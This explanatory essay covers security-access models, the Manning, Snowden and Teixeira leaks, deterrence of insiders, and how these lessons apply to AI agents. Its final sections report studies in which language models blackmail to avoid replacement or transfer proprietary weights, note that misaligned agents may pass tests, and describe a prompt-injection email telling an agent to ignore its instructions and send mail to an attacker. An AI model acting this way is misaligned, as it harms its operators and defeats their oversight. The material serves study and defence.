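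Brewer and Nash put all the files about one company into a "company dataset", and the datasets of competing companies into a "conflict of interest class". A user may open a file only if every file the user has opened before meets one of two conditions:

- It belongs to the same company as the new file.
- It belongs to a different conflict of interest class.

Suppose the firm advises Bank A, Oil Company A and Oil Company B. A new analyst may open any of their files. After opening one from Oil Company A, the analyst can still open Bank A's files but never Oil Company B's. A colleague who starts with Oil Company B faces the opposite restriction. The two may have identical jobs and equally good records, but their permissions differ because they chose different files.

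These choices affect staffing. A firm that advises five car makers needs at least five analysts. If all five also choose to work on Oil Company A, none of them can open Oil Company B's files.

#### Copying across the wall

An analyst could still leak information by copying it. If one analyst copies Oil Company A's plans into Bank A's files, another analyst who advises Bank A and Oil Company B can read them there. Brewer and Nash therefore allowed users to write to a company's files only if they could not read confidential information about any other company. They exempted "sanitized" information, which has been disguised so that the company it came from cannot be identified.

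The rule stops the leak, but an analyst who has read the files of both Bank A and Oil Company A can no longer write to either. In *On the Chinese Wall Model*, Kessler (1992) considered this very restrictive and proposed allowing more writing and adding new walls to block the resulting indirect flows.

#### Labels and history

Brewer and Nash claimed that the Bell-LaPadula model could not represent their policy correctly. An office could give each analyst a permitted set of compartments in advance. With three conflict classes of three companies each, there are 3³ = 27 ways to choose one company from every class. But the analysts would lose their freedom to choose the companies themselves. If an analyst fell ill, a manager could not safely reassign the work without knowing which files the replacement had already read, and the labels do not record that.

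In *Lattice-Based Enforcement of Chinese Walls*, Sandhu (1992) replied that the difficulty came from treating users and their programs as the same thing. If each program has its own fixed label, an analyst can write to Bank A's files with a program that cannot read Oil Company A's, and use another program for Oil Company A. The user's label grows as the user chooses clients. Sandhu acknowledges in the slides *The Chinese Wall Lattice* that the policy needs "some kind of dynamic labelling". So a lattice can represent the Chinese Wall, but only if the system updates users' labels according to what they have done.

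The original model also assumed that each company belonged to exactly one conflict class. But an oil company with a chemicals business may compete with a chemical manufacturer that does not compete with other oil companies. T. Y. Lin criticized this assumption in 1989, and *Chinese Wall Security Policy Model*, a later book chapter, cites him as having found a major flaw in the original proof.

Brewer and Nash showed that their rule could work alongside Clark and Wilson's triples. An analyst who may open several clients' files might be allowed to use a spreadsheet program on only some of them. They warned that the computer must keep one access history for each person, not a separate one for each program the person uses. Otherwise, an analyst could open Oil Company A's files with one program and Oil Company B's with another.

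### From what people can reach to what they can do

Irwin has to change the ledger to pay suppliers, so least privilege alone would allow it. Clark and Wilson also restricted how Irwin could change it, by requiring an approved program and evidence from two other people. Brewer and Nash added that a person's permissions could depend on what that person had done before.

Parts of the Clark-Wilson model were older. Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 principles included a preference for locks that need two keys, and the programs they placed between users and files resemble transformation procedures. But they offered these programs as an option for designers, whereas Clark and Wilson wanted such programs to be the only way to reach the data that mattered.

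The restrictions work best when people can list the legitimate changes in advance. A bank can write programs for deposits, withdrawals and transfers, and have someone certify each one. This is much harder for Captain Adams's convoy plan, because almost any edit could be legitimate and a program can't easily check whether a new route is a good one.

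## Need-to-share and the Manning and Snowden leaks

Need-to-know can fail by keeping information from people who could have used it, as it did at Oak Ridge. The 9/11 Commission thought the same thing had happened across the American government, and its 2004 report called resistance to sharing information the biggest obstacle to analysis that draws on every source. For example, the NSA had information that would have helped identify Nawaf al Hazmi, later one of the hijackers, in January 2000. The agency had not distributed it, and nobody asked for it. In other cases, an agency distributed information only within a compartment or could not share it when asked.

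The 9/11 Commission concluded that agencies should replace their "need-to-know" culture with a "need-to-share" one, though nobody can know whether better sharing would have stopped the attacks.

### Why agencies withhold information

The Commission objected that need-to-know assumes someone can tell in advance who will need a piece of information. An analyst with a report of an intercepted telephone call doesn't know what is in another agency's files, and the call may matter only when combined with a visa application there. The official with the visa application can't ask for the report without knowing it exists. Combining facts can make harmless ones sensitive, which is a reason to restrict them, but it can also make seemingly useless ones valuable.

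The Commission also criticized the incentives. Someone who shares too much risks criminal, civil or internal penalties, while there were few rewards for sharing and no punishments for withholding. Suppose an analyst is deciding whether to send a report to another agency. Let p be the chance that the report helps prevent an attack, B the benefit of preventing it, q the chance that sending the report causes a leak, and H the harm from the leak. The country gains from sharing if:

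pB > qH

The analyst bears part of the harm from a leak but gets little credit for the benefit of sharing. Withholding the report is therefore safer for the analyst's career, however large B is. Many analysts will still share it because they care about preventing attacks.

### From the Commission's proposal to the cable database

The Commission wanted agencies to separate the facts in a report from the details of how they obtained them, and to circulate the facts as widely as possible. A reader who needed the details could query the network, which would grant or refuse access under set rules and record the query. Agencies could search each other's databases, but controls would apply to the data as well as to the network.

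The Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004 created a director of national intelligence and a National Counterterrorism Center, and it required steps to share information about terrorism, according to the Center for Public Integrity. It also called for technology that would limit people's access based on their roles.

The State Department's cables, messages between Washington and its embassies, became part of this effort. A program to put State Department information on the military's Secret network, SIPRNet, began in 2003 and became a database called Net-Centric Diplomacy three years later, according to trial testimony reported by Courthouse News. The Defense Department and the director of national intelligence agreed in 2005 to pay for it, Deccan Herald reported. The Foreign Service Journal (2011), summarizing a *Washington Post* article, blamed design flaws and user confusion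 for filling the database with cables that were never meant to leave the department.

Patrick Kennedy, a senior State Department official, described the arrangement at a March 2011 hearing, published as the Senate Homeland Security Committee's *Information Sharing in the Era of WikiLeaks* (2012). The State Department sent its reporting to more than 65 agencies. Kennedy thought it would be a grave mistake for his department to decide who at each agency should get which cable, so it left that to the agencies. But on SIPRNet, the owner of each site decided who could use it, and anyone on the network could open a site that had no password. As a result, nobody decided whether a particular soldier needed a particular cable. The network worked much like a system-high computer on which nobody had filled in the lists of permitted readers.

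### Manning

Private Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst, went to a base in Iraq in October 2009. Over the next several months she sent large numbers of classified files to WikiLeaks, a website that published secret documents. An Army appeals court recounts the facts in *United States v. Manning* (FindLaw).

Manning had a clearance that covered compartmented intelligence, had signed two nondisclosure agreements and had made a slide show warning against posting sensitive information on the internet. Her duties included downloading reports of military incidents and plotting them on maps, which gave her a reason to read incident reports from Iraq. But she could also read incident reports from Afghanistan, assessments of detainees at Guantanamo Bay and cables from embassies all over the world. One cable she leaked was about a dispute between Britain, the Netherlands and Iceland.

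According to the court, Manning downloaded about 250,000 cables and 700 detainee assessments. The Washington Times (2017) reports more than 400,000 records from the Iraq War, and Senator Susan Collins referred at the hearing to some 90,000 intelligence reports. Together these total roughly 740,000, consistent with the figure of more than 700,000 in MPR News' *Manning's conviction, 35-year sentence upheld* (2014).

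#### How she copied the files

Manning downloaded the cables with Wget, a program that fetches many files automatically, and wrote them to compact discs. She told an acquaintance online that she brought in discs labeled as music, erased the music and replaced it with files. The military had already blocked thumb drives but not disc writers.

The system allowed Manning to read any cable, and only her method of copying was forbidden. She used Wget, which was not authorized on her computer. The court held that she had exceeded her authorized access because the program bypassed the database's normal web page. The judges wrote that the case would have presented "a different issue" if she had clicked through the page for each of the 75 or so cables in question.

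The web page slowed down anyone copying cables by hand. If each cable took 30 seconds to find and save, 250,000 would take about 2,083 hours, or 149 shifts of 14 hours. A daily limit on downloads per person would have similarly slowed even someone using a program like Wget.

#### Why nobody noticed

Thomas Ferguson, a defense intelligence official, told the Senate Homeland Security Committee that the military had knowingly taken a risk. It wanted soldiers in war zones to move information quickly between networks, including those of allies, so it let many of them copy files to removable media. Many agencies in the United States had blocked such copying for a decade or more. The Defense Department had begun installing monitoring software in 2008, and about 40 percent of its systems in the continental United States had it at the time of the leak. The software was not available in the war zone,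 where Ferguson said the computers were "cobbled together" from different systems.

Collins pointed out that her credit card company could detect unusual charges almost immediately, while the military had missed a quarter of a million downloads in less than two months. That is over 4,000 a day, far more than any analyst could read.

Supervisors also failed to use the controls they had. An Army investigation found that Manning's immediate superiors did not follow procedures for overseeing the secure area, CBS News reported. O'Brien writes in *US v Pfc. Manning, Secretary of the Army 15-6* that the officer responsible for information security received a letter for failing to make sure the facility was properly certified.

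#### What changed

The State Department cut off SIPRNet's access to the cable database in November 2010 but continued to send cables through other systems, including the Top Secret network. By the time of the hearing, the Defense Department had disabled writing to removable media on about 88 percent of its SIPRNet computers. The rest could still write to removable media under strict controls, such as designated machines that required two people. The department also planned to give every SIPRNet user an identity card by the end of 2012, and then to tie each person's access to their role.

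### Executive Order 13587 and user activity monitoring

President Obama issued *Executive Order 13587* in October 2011. The order kept the goal of sharing classified information immediately with authorized users but called for "sophisticated and vigilant means" of doing so securely. According to DVIDS's *Obama Announces New Classified Information Safeguards*, agencies with classified networks had to appoint a senior official for sharing and safeguarding, run a program to detect and prevent insider threats, and assess their own compliance. Infosecurity Magazine's *White House issues order to plug future WikiLeaks* reported that the attorney general and the director of national intelligence would lead a task force on insider threats. Standards issued under the order in 2012 required agencies to monitor what users did on classified networks.

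User activity monitoring usually works in four steps:

1. Software on each computer records actions such as opening, printing and copying files.
2. The system compares the record with fixed rules and with what the user, or others in the same job, normally do.
3. It alerts an investigator to anything unusual.
4. The investigator finds out whether the user's duties explain it.

The investigator is needed because unusual behavior is much more common than theft. Suppose a network has 500,000 users, five of whom are stealing files. If the software detects four of the five but also flags one honest user in 1,000, it produces four correct alerts and about 500 false ones. Raising the threshold would reduce the false alerts, but a thief could then copy more files without attracting attention.

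The Federation of American Scientists' *Agencies Boost Surveillance of Classified Networks* (2011) argued that more than 99.9 percent of classified documents don't leak, though all of them would now be under enhanced surveillance. The percentage reflects the honesty of most users, but it is a poor measure of risk because a single user can leak hundreds of thousands of documents.

### Snowden

Edward Snowden was a contractor who administered computers for the NSA in Hawaii. In June 2013, newspapers began publishing secret documents he had given to journalists. The House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures* (2016) is the most detailed official account of how he obtained them.

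Snowden had a Top Secret clearance. A contractor reinvestigated him in 2011 and found nothing against him, but it did not check his earlier employment at the CIA or speak to his supervisors there. In 2010 the CIA had refused him access to its information because of an entry in the government's clearance database. The NSA missed the entry because it checked the database before the entry appeared. The committee said it was unclear whether knowing about the entry would have changed the NSA's decision to take him on.

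#### Why administrators escape need-to-know

System administrators don't need to read the files they keep available. But on an ordinary system, an administrator usually needs an account that can open a file to back it up, move it to another server or repair its permissions. If the owner of a report limits it to three readers, the computer enforces that limit with a list that the administrator can ignore or change, so the administrator is in effect a fourth reader whom the owner never approved.

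Ware's task force had anticipated part of this problem in 1970, when it wrote that a security officer's power to authorize others should not include permission to read the files. Encryption can help enforce this rule. If the owner encrypts a report and someone other than the administrator controls the key, the administrator can move the report without being able to read it.

Snowden's job included moving large numbers of files between servers. According to the House committee, he began mass downloads in July 2012, using Wget and a similar program. Both were available on NSA networks because administrators had legitimate uses for them. If a site's pages were numbered, he wrote a short script to collect them all. He then used his privileges to search other employees' personal network drives, and he asked several colleagues for their security credentials to reach files his own account could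 not. The committee wrote that none of his methods required advanced computer skills.

Another administrator noticed that Snowden's network drive was unusually full and asked him about it. Snowden gave an explanation consistent with his job. Monitoring software would also have had difficulty distinguishing his copying from legitimate work, because copying thousands of files, which was suspicious for an analyst like Manning, could be routine for an administrator.

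#### How many documents?

The House Intelligence Committee said that Snowden removed more than 1.5 million documents, although its press release, *Intel Committee Releases Declassified Snowden Report* (2016), called the number an estimate. The Defense Department reviewed all 1.5 million, while the intelligence agencies assessed the damage from only a small subset. Alan Rusbridger, then editor of *The Guardian*, told a British parliamentary committee in December 2013 that his newspaper had seen about 58,000.

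These figures don't necessarily conflict, because Snowden could have copied far more than he gave to one newspaper. He has insisted he did not share the full collection with anyone. Outsiders can't check the larger number. The committee did not interview Snowden or his co-workers, but relied on officials who had read reports of interviews with the co-workers. The Intercept's *Newly Declassified House Intel Report on Snowden Is Rifled With Obvious Falsehoods* (2016) reported that Snowden and other critics rejected the committee's conclusions. Common Dreams (2016) called the committee's summary one-sided and "contemptuous of fact".

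#### The two-person rule for administrators

In June 2013 the NSA's director, General Keith Alexander, said the agency would introduce a two-person rule for system administrators. Under such a rule, one administrator requests a sensitive action, such as copying files to a removable disk, and the computer carries it out only after a second administrator approves. This is the separation of duty that Clark and Wilson wanted for payments, applied to system administrators.

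If one administrator in 1,000 is dishonest and the computer pairs administrators at random, only about one pair in a million consists of two dishonest people. The rule is weaker in practice because the second person may approve requests without checking them. If careless approvers let through one improper request in five, a thief would need five attempts on average, though each refusal might alert someone. The colleagues who gave Snowden their credentials might well have approved his requests too.

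The rule also takes a lot of labor. If 1,000 administrators each spend an hour a day on actions that another must watch, the watching takes 1,000 hours a day, the work of 125 full-time employees. Alexander announced in August 2013 that the NSA would replace about 90 percent of its roughly 1,000 administrators with automation. At the same rate of dishonesty, this would reduce the chance of employing at least one dishonest administrator from 63 percent to about 10 percent. But it would also concentrate power in the remaining 100 and in the software that replaced the others.

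The House committee wrote in 2016 that the Defense Department's inspector general had recently reported that the NSA had not yet effectively carried out its security improvements.

### Teixeira

Jack Teixeira maintained computer networks for an intelligence wing of the Massachusetts Air National Guard. He had a Top Secret clearance because the networks carried Top Secret information, but his job didn't require him to study it. He took classified documents from his workplace and posted photographs of them on the chat platform Discord, where they attracted wide attention in 2023.

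The Air Force's inspector general examined the rule compliance and working environment of Teixeira's unit, according to the Air Force's *Results of Investigation into A1C Texiera’s Unit*. Members of the unit knew of as many as four instances of questionable activity by Teixeira, but his superiors did not restrict his access or alert the proper authorities, according to The Day's *Air Force disciplines 15 people in Discord leaks investigation*. The inspector general also criticized the unit for encouraging its computer staff to attend intelligence briefings to understand why their work mattered. This practice made it harder for colleagues to question whether someone needed to know particular information.

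Ferguson had described a similar problem to senators in 2011. He said supervisors needed training to recognize worrying behavior, but that some who recognized it were afraid to act because it might reflect badly on them. In Teixeira's case, people had recognized a problem, so more monitoring might only have produced another warning that they ignored.

### Did sharing go too far?

The three leaks differ enough that no single control would have reliably prevented all of them. The table gives a rough judgment of each control.

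| Control | Manning | Snowden | Teixeira |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on access by role | Strong: she did not need most of the files | Weak unless they also limit administrators | Strong if maintaining a network does not include reading its contents |
| Limits on removable media | Strong: she used discs | Uncertain: administrators may be exempt | Weak: he could take paper |
| Alerts for mass copying | Strong | Moderate: his job involved moving many files | Weak: he took relatively few documents |
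| Approval by a second person | Strong for writing discs | Moderate: colleagues trusted him | Weak unless it covers printing |

The main evidence that sharing went too far is the cable database. Manning could read a quarter of a million cables because the State Department had copied them to SIPRNet, a Defense Department network, and few soldiers in Iraq probably needed a cable about Iceland. But Kennedy told the Senate Homeland Security Committee that the State Department had distributed 2.4 million cables through its other systems over the same period, about ten times as many as it put on SIPRNet. Wide distribution alone therefore doesn't explain the leak.

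Senator Joseph Lieberman, the committee's chairman, thought that restricting sharing again would be "putting an axe to a problem that requires a scalpel". He and Collins wanted agencies to keep sharing and add role-based access and monitoring. Their position fits Manning's case best, because the military gave her broad access without effective monitoring, whereas the Commission had asked for controls on the data and a record of each query. Collins also warned that agencies could define roles so narrowly that analysts would again be unable to get what they needed. This risk is real because whoever defines a role has to predict what the person in it will need, and the Commission had criticized the assumption that such prediction is possible.

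Other critics blame overclassification and the number of people with clearances. Ferguson confirmed that hundreds of thousands of people could open any SIPRNet site without a password. Halving the number of users would halve the expected number of leaked documents, but limiting an analyst like Manning to 2,500 relevant cables instead of 250,000 would cut that number by 99 percent. Fewer clearances and fewer unnecessary secrets would help, but narrower access would probably help more.

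Some people defend the leaks. In a brief supporting Manning's appeal, the American Civil Liberties Union argued that using the Espionage Act against whistleblowers was unconstitutional and allowed selective prosecution, according to The Intercept's *Chelsea Manning Appeals Unprecedented Conviction* (2016). The harm from Manning's leak was also smaller than some critics had claimed. A 2011 government assessment, which The Washington Times described after its release in 2017, found that the leaked documents had little effect on the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. But Kennedy said some foreign governments had become less willing to share information with American diplomats.

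Snowden's disclosures had a clearer public benefit, because they revealed that the NSA was collecting Americans' telephone records in bulk. In May 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that the law the government relied on did not authorize this, and Congress voted to end the program the following month. The House Intelligence Committee said that the vast majority of the documents he took had nothing to do with individual privacy. Both points can be true, since he took far more than he needed to expose one program.

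Access controls can't settle this argument, because a whistleblower and a spy may copy the same file in the same way. An agency that wants to hear about illegal programs needs a way for employees to report them without taking documents home. The committee said such channels existed and that it found no evidence Snowden had used them to question surveillance. Snowden said he had raised concerns with several NSA officials and would have faced retaliation for doing so.

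## Oaths, vetting and punishment, and what AI agents lack

Most of the people who could have copied the files that Manning and Snowden took never did, so access controls cannot explain their restraint. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) lists what a person needs to commit espionage: an opportunity, the idea of doing it, a motive, a lack of internal constraints, and external constraints that don't work. Need-to-know reduces the opportunity. Agencies use vetting, promises and punishment to address the other conditions.

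### Vetting

Before an agency grants a clearance, investigators look into the applicant's jobs, finances, criminal record and foreign contacts. An official then weighs the results against thirteen "adjudicative guidelines", including ones on allegiance, foreign influence, debt, drug use and past handling of protected information. The guidelines list both worrying facts and mitigating circumstances. For example, a gambling debt counts more heavily than a hospital bill the applicant is steadily paying off.

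Money troubles matter partly because a foreign agent can offer to relieve them. Herbig describes how Tai Shen Kuo, a Louisiana businessman who collected information for China, cultivated Gregg Bergersen, a Pentagon weapons analyst. Kuo took Bergersen to Las Vegas and paid for his gambling.

People also change after the investigation ends. Agencies used to reinvestigate people with Top Secret clearances about every five years and those with Secret clearances about every ten, so someone who fell into debt a year after a Secret investigation might have gone nine years without another review. Continuous vetting fills this gap with automated checks of criminal, financial and other records, but these checks can't detect resentment or a new loyalty until it leaves a record.

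### Promises and penalties

Access to classified information requires signing a nondisclosure agreement, Standard Form 312. Signers promise not to give classified information to anyone without authorization, and to check first if they are unsure whether something is classified. The promise still applies after they leave the job. They also assign to the government any royalties they earn from an unauthorized disclosure.

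Employees of intelligence agencies usually also agree to prepublication review. Before they publish a book or article about their work, they must send it to the agency, which can ask them to remove secrets.

The quickest penalty for breaking these rules is loss of clearance. An agency can impose it without a criminal trial, and it often ends a career, because the person can no longer hold any job that requires access to classified information.

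The most severe penalties come from the Espionage Act of 1917. Mishandling or disclosing national defense information carries up to ten years in prison. Delivering it to a foreign government can carry a life sentence or, in some cases, death. Herbig notes that convictions under these laws require strong evidence of what the accused knew and intended. Prosecutors often accept a plea to a lesser charge because they lack that evidence, or because a trial would reveal classified information or the methods used to catch the spy.

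### Snepp v. United States

The problem of revealing secrets in court influenced the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Snepp v. United States* (1980). Frank Snepp joined the CIA in 1968 and promised not to publish anything about the agency without its approval. After leaving in 1976, he published *Decent Interval*, a book about the agency's activities in South Vietnam, without submitting it for review. The government sued him for breaking the agreement but conceded, for the purposes of the case, that the book contained no classified information.

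The trial judge ordered Snepp to submit his future writing for review and to give up his profits, which already included about $60,000 in advances. An appeals court upheld the order on review but not the one on profits. It thought Snepp's duty of trust covered only classified information, so the government could recover a token sum, or punitive damages if it proved serious wrongdoing to a jury.

The Supreme Court restored the order on profits. It held that Snepp had breached his duty of trust whether or not the book contained secrets, because the CIA had lost the chance to check. The agency knows enough to recognize when a detail that might look harmless to an author could expose a source. The director of the CIA had testified that Snepp's book and others like it had made sources nervous and led some to stop working with the agency.

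The court preferred taking the profits to punitive damages because a jury trial over damages could force the CIA to disclose some of the secrets Snepp had promised to protect. The court said the government would rarely take that risk. Taking the profits required no such disclosure, and the court called this remedy "swift and sure" and "tailored to deter".

Three justices dissented. Justice Stevens wrote that no statute, contract or rule of common law authorized the remedy. He also argued that the agreement existed to protect confidential information, which the government conceded Snepp had not revealed.

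### When a penalty deters

The usual economic account of punishment goes back to a 1968 article by Gary Becker. In its simplest form, a penalty deters someone if:

p × L > G

Here p is the probability of detection and punishment, L is the loss the person would then suffer, and G is the expected gain from the crime.

Suppose a foreign agent offers an analyst $50,000 for a file. The analyst earns $80,000 a year and would go to prison for ten years if caught, losing $800,000 in pay. If the analyst thinks the chance of being caught is 20 percent, the expected loss is 0.2 × $800,000 = $160,000, which is more than the bribe. The offer is worth taking only if the analyst puts the chance below $50,000 / $800,000, or 6.25 percent. Because the decision depends on the analyst's own estimate, even an effective monitoring system deters analysts only if they know about it.

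The condition also explains why the remedy in *Snepp* suits books better than secret sales. The CIA will almost certainly notice a published book, so p is close to 1, and taking the profits removes the financial reason to skip the review. A spy who sells secrets with only a 30 percent chance of being caught can still expect to keep 70 percent of the price on average, even if being caught means losing all of it. The remedy also does not deter someone who gives secrets away.

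#### What the condition omits

Many cleared people would refuse to sell a file even if they were certain nobody would find out. Loyalty is a deterrent besides punishment, and it does not depend on the probability of being caught.

Ideology and anger can work in the opposite direction. Hassan Abujihaad, a Navy signalman, went to prison for disclosing a battle group's planned movements to a website that supported violent jihad. He was helping a cause he believed in, so an estimate of G that counted only money would be close to zero. For an angry employee, harm to the agency can be part of the gain.

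People also deceive themselves about what they are doing. A hidden camera in Kuo's rental car recorded Bergersen saying he would go to jail if anyone found out he had shared a classified report. He then let Kuo copy out large sections of it. He knew the penalty, but he thought the information was going to Taiwan, regarded Kuo as a friend, and hoped for a consulting job after he retired.

### What 209 spies can show

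Herbig's 2017 study came from the Defense Personnel and Security Research Center, which the Defense Department founded in 1986 after discovering that John Walker, a Navy radioman, had led a spy ring for years. The center keeps a database of Americans who committed espionage or related offenses. The study covers 209 of them and groups them by when they began offending. Researchers coded each person's motives from press reports, court records, books and similar sources. The table shows the share of people for whom each motive was the only or main one.

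| Main motive | Began 1947–1979 (68 people) | Began 1980–1989 (74 people) | Began 1990–2015 (67 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 44% | 63% | 37% |
| Divided loyalties | 22% | 18% | 35% |
| Disgruntlement | 17% | 7% | 15% |
| Ingratiation | 7% | 9% | 10% |
| Coercion | 7% | 0% | 0% |

"Divided loyalties" means putting another country or cause before the United States. This motive became almost as common as money in the most recent group, though that group includes more leakers, exporters of restricted technology and unregistered foreign agents. Motives inferred from published sources are also uncertain, particularly when the only evidence is what a spy said after being caught.

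Espionage seldom paid well. In the most recent group, 68 percent received nothing. They may still have wanted money, because about half of the unpaid spies across all three groups were caught before they could pass anything on.

The study cannot measure how well punishment deters spying, because it covers only known offenders. It leaves out people who were deterred by the threat of prison and spies who have not been caught. Sentences of one to five years rose from 12 percent of the first group to 42 percent of the third, while the number of known offenders who began spying each year fell from 7.4 in the 1980s to about 2.6 after 1990. These figures don't show that lighter sentences reduce spying, because the Soviet Union, once the main customer for American secrets, collapsed during this time, and prosecutors began using a wider range of laws.

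Some evidence suggests that spies now have shorter careers. The share who spied for at least five years fell from 37 percent in the first group to 18 percent in the third. Part of this fall is an artifact, since someone who began in 2012 could not have spied for five years by 2015, and some long-term spies may still be undetected. The threat of prison did not deter the 209 people in the study, many of whom wanted something other than money.

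### What an AI agent has to lose

An AI agent has no salary, savings or liberty to lose. American law treats it as property, so it has no legal duties, and any liability falls on the people and companies that develop or use it. An operator can make an agent promise to keep secrets, but no court can punish the agent for breaking that promise.

Legal liability can still influence the company. If it expects a 1 percent chance each year that its agent will cause a leak for which it would have to pay $10 million in damages, it has a reason to spend up to $100,000 a year to prevent it. The incentive is weaker if victims can't trace the leak to the company or if the law protects it from lawsuits.

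Government agencies are often immune from lawsuits. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, give the example of a prison warden who fabricates a doctor's note to withhold a prisoner's medicine, which permanently damages the prisoner's eyesight. The prisoner can sue a human warden under a federal civil rights law, even if the state is immune. If an AI agent runs the prison and does the same, there may be nobody to sue, because that law applies only to a "person".

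Vetting carries over to AI agents better than punishment does, though an agent has no past jobs or neighbors to investigate. Developers can instead test the same model with a temptation a thousand times, which no agency could do with an applicant. The result also applies to every copy of the model under similar conditions, but so do the model's flaws. An agency with 1,000 employees might have one spy, but if it runs 1,000 copies of a model with a hidden flaw, the same situation may trigger the flaw in all of them.

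### Simulated insiders

In June 2025 the AI company Anthropic published experiments on what it called "agentic misalignment". In the experiments, language models worked in simulated companies and had opportunities to harm their employers. Other researchers have since used the scenarios to test newer models.

*TrustMI* (2026) reports results for six open models in a blackmail scenario where the model has an explicit goal and faces replacement. Qwen 3.5 27B took the harmful action in 76 percent of runs. The other five models never did, including a smaller Qwen model and a much larger Llama model, so neither family nor size reliably predicted behavior. Because the samples were small, the true rate for any of the five could be as high as 13 percent.

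The researchers also altered the models' internal activity to change how far they trusted their users. The rate for Qwen 3.5 27B varied from 8 to 92 percent, depending on the strength and direction of the change. A good result on one test may therefore not hold if something else changes the model's internal state.

*Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) describes a simpler test, in which a model could either transfer a company's proprietary model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system, or decline. It chose to transfer them in 24 of 30 runs. This was one example from a larger study, so the 80 percent figure does not show how often models misbehave in general. The prompt also called the transfer fictional, and a model may behave differently when it has reason to think the consequences are real.

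Such tests resemble sting operations. They can show that a model will do something harmful under certain conditions, but not how often those conditions arise in actual use. A clean result is also hard to interpret. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) compares a misaligned agent to a human insider who appears loyal and passes security audits, and argues that no test before deployment can detect such an agent. This is true by definition, because the survey's definition covers only agents that behave correctly in tests. It doesn't establish how common such agents are, but the possibility that one could pass is a good reason to keep monitoring agents after testing.

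### Building agents that follow the law

O'Keefe and colleagues want developers to build obedience to the law into agents instead of relying on penalties afterward. They call a loyal agent a "henchman" if it breaks the law whenever the benefit to its user exceeds the expected cost. It resembles the "bad man" whom the judge Oliver Wendell Holmes described in 1897, who cares about the law only because of its consequences. A law-following agent is also loyal to its user, but it refuses illegal orders even if nobody would find out.

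For a henchman, L in the deterrence condition is the user's loss. If the agent is good at hiding its crimes, p falls and the condition fails. A law-following agent doesn't make this calculation, so it behaves more like the loyal analyst who would refuse any price.

O'Keefe and colleagues would give agents legal duties without giving them rights. In high-stakes settings such as government, anyone who wanted to use an agent might first have to show that it follows the law. They compare this to the rules that keep people with certain convictions out of some government jobs and usually prevent convicted felons from getting a clearance. They don't expect agents to obey every law perfectly, and they leave open which laws should apply.

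The proposal depends on tests that can distinguish an agent that follows the law from one that only appears to, which is the problem the survey describes. It would also leave most need-to-know decisions unresolved, because the law seldom specifies which files a task requires. An agent that is trying to obey the law may still send a secret if a document falsely states that the recipient has a clearance, as an honest clerk might.

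### Giving an agent something to lose

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) consider future systems that are about as capable as people, can plan strategically, and have goals that conflict with their owners' goals. They argue that threatening such a system with punishment would not work, because it already expects its owner to shut it down or retrain it. In the deterrence condition, L is how much worse off the system would be if punished than if not. If it will be shut down either way, L is zero, so p × L cannot exceed a positive gain, however likely detection is.

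Salib and Goldstein model the relationship as a prisoner's dilemma. Humans and AI systems can each attack the other or leave it alone.

| | AI attacks | AI leaves humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AI 0 |
| **Humans leave AI alone** | Humans 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both prefer peace to mutual attack. The payoff numbers are invented, and only their order matters. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that different assumptions about the payoffs could produce a different game.

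Their remedy is to let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue. A system might, for example, do medical research in exchange for computing time to use for its own goals. Suppose it expects 10 hours of computing time a week for the next 100 weeks and would lose all 1,000 hours if caught stealing. The expected loss from a theft worth 200 hours would then exceed the gain if the chance of detection were above 20 percent. They think a simple promise not to shut systems down would work less well, because humans could not credibly commit to keeping it as the systems became more capable.

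This addresses the missing L directly, but it works only if the system has stable goals, values future payments and believes that people will honor the contract. It would also give a partly trusted system resources it could use against its owner. Salib and Goldstein accept that catastrophic conflict could still occur. Their argument is about rivals with long-term plans, so it is less useful for an office agent that leaks a file because it misunderstood an instruction.

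### Relying on access limits instead

Another response is to compensate for the missing threat of punishment with tighter access limits. Suppose an employee can read 2,000 files, and fear of punishment stops nine out of ten people who would otherwise misuse them. An agent that is tempted as often but has no such fear is ten times as likely to misuse a file. Its operator would have to limit it to 200 files to keep the expected loss the same.

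Nobody knows whether an agent is tempted as often as an employee. It has no gambling debts or resentment over a missed promotion, but it may follow a malicious instruction that an employee would reject. The calculation therefore can't determine how many files an agent should have access to, but it shows why copying an employee's permissions to an agent is a poor default.

Access limits have an important advantage over the other two approaches because they don't depend on what the agent wants. An agent that can't open a file can't leak it deliberately, by mistake or because someone tricked it. But people must set the limits correctly, and the limits can't protect the files the agent needs for its work. Law-following design could reduce misuse of those files, even if nobody can yet verify it well enough to justify wider access. Contracts and property rights are harder to justify, since it is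 unclear whether present agents have lasting goals that a payment could serve.

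## Security labels in AI agent systems

An agent that is allowed to open a file can still send it to the wrong person. Designers of multilevel computers used security labels to limit the same risk in programs. Several research groups have built similar checks into AI agents, mainly to defend against prompt injection.

### Prompt injection

In a prompt injection, someone puts an instruction in text that an agent will read, and the agent wrongly follows it. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to summarize recent emails about a project and send the summary to a manager. One of the emails tells the agent to ignore its instructions and send the top email in the mailbox to an attacker. The agent can obey because it has permission to read and send the user's mail.

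The attack works because a language model receives the user's request, the developer's instructions and the contents of the emails as one stream of text, called its context. Fokou (2026), in *PARALLAX*, points out that the model processes all of this through the same mechanism, and nothing in its design separates trusted instructions from untrusted data. Developers can train a model to ignore instructions in data, or use a second model to detect them, but determined attackers get past both defenses. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, cite a study that bypassed a combination of two such defenses every time and 12 others with similar ease.

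A cleared officer would probably notice that a fuel supplier has no authority to give orders, and could go to prison for handing over a convoy plan anyway. An agent is more like the text editor in the earlier example, which ran with Captain Adams's permissions but followed the instructions of Evans, the programmer who wrote it. The agent is harder to deal with in one respect, because it can pass every inspection and start following an attacker's instructions only when it opens an email. Evans hid the extra code before Adams ran the editor, so a careful inspection might have found it.

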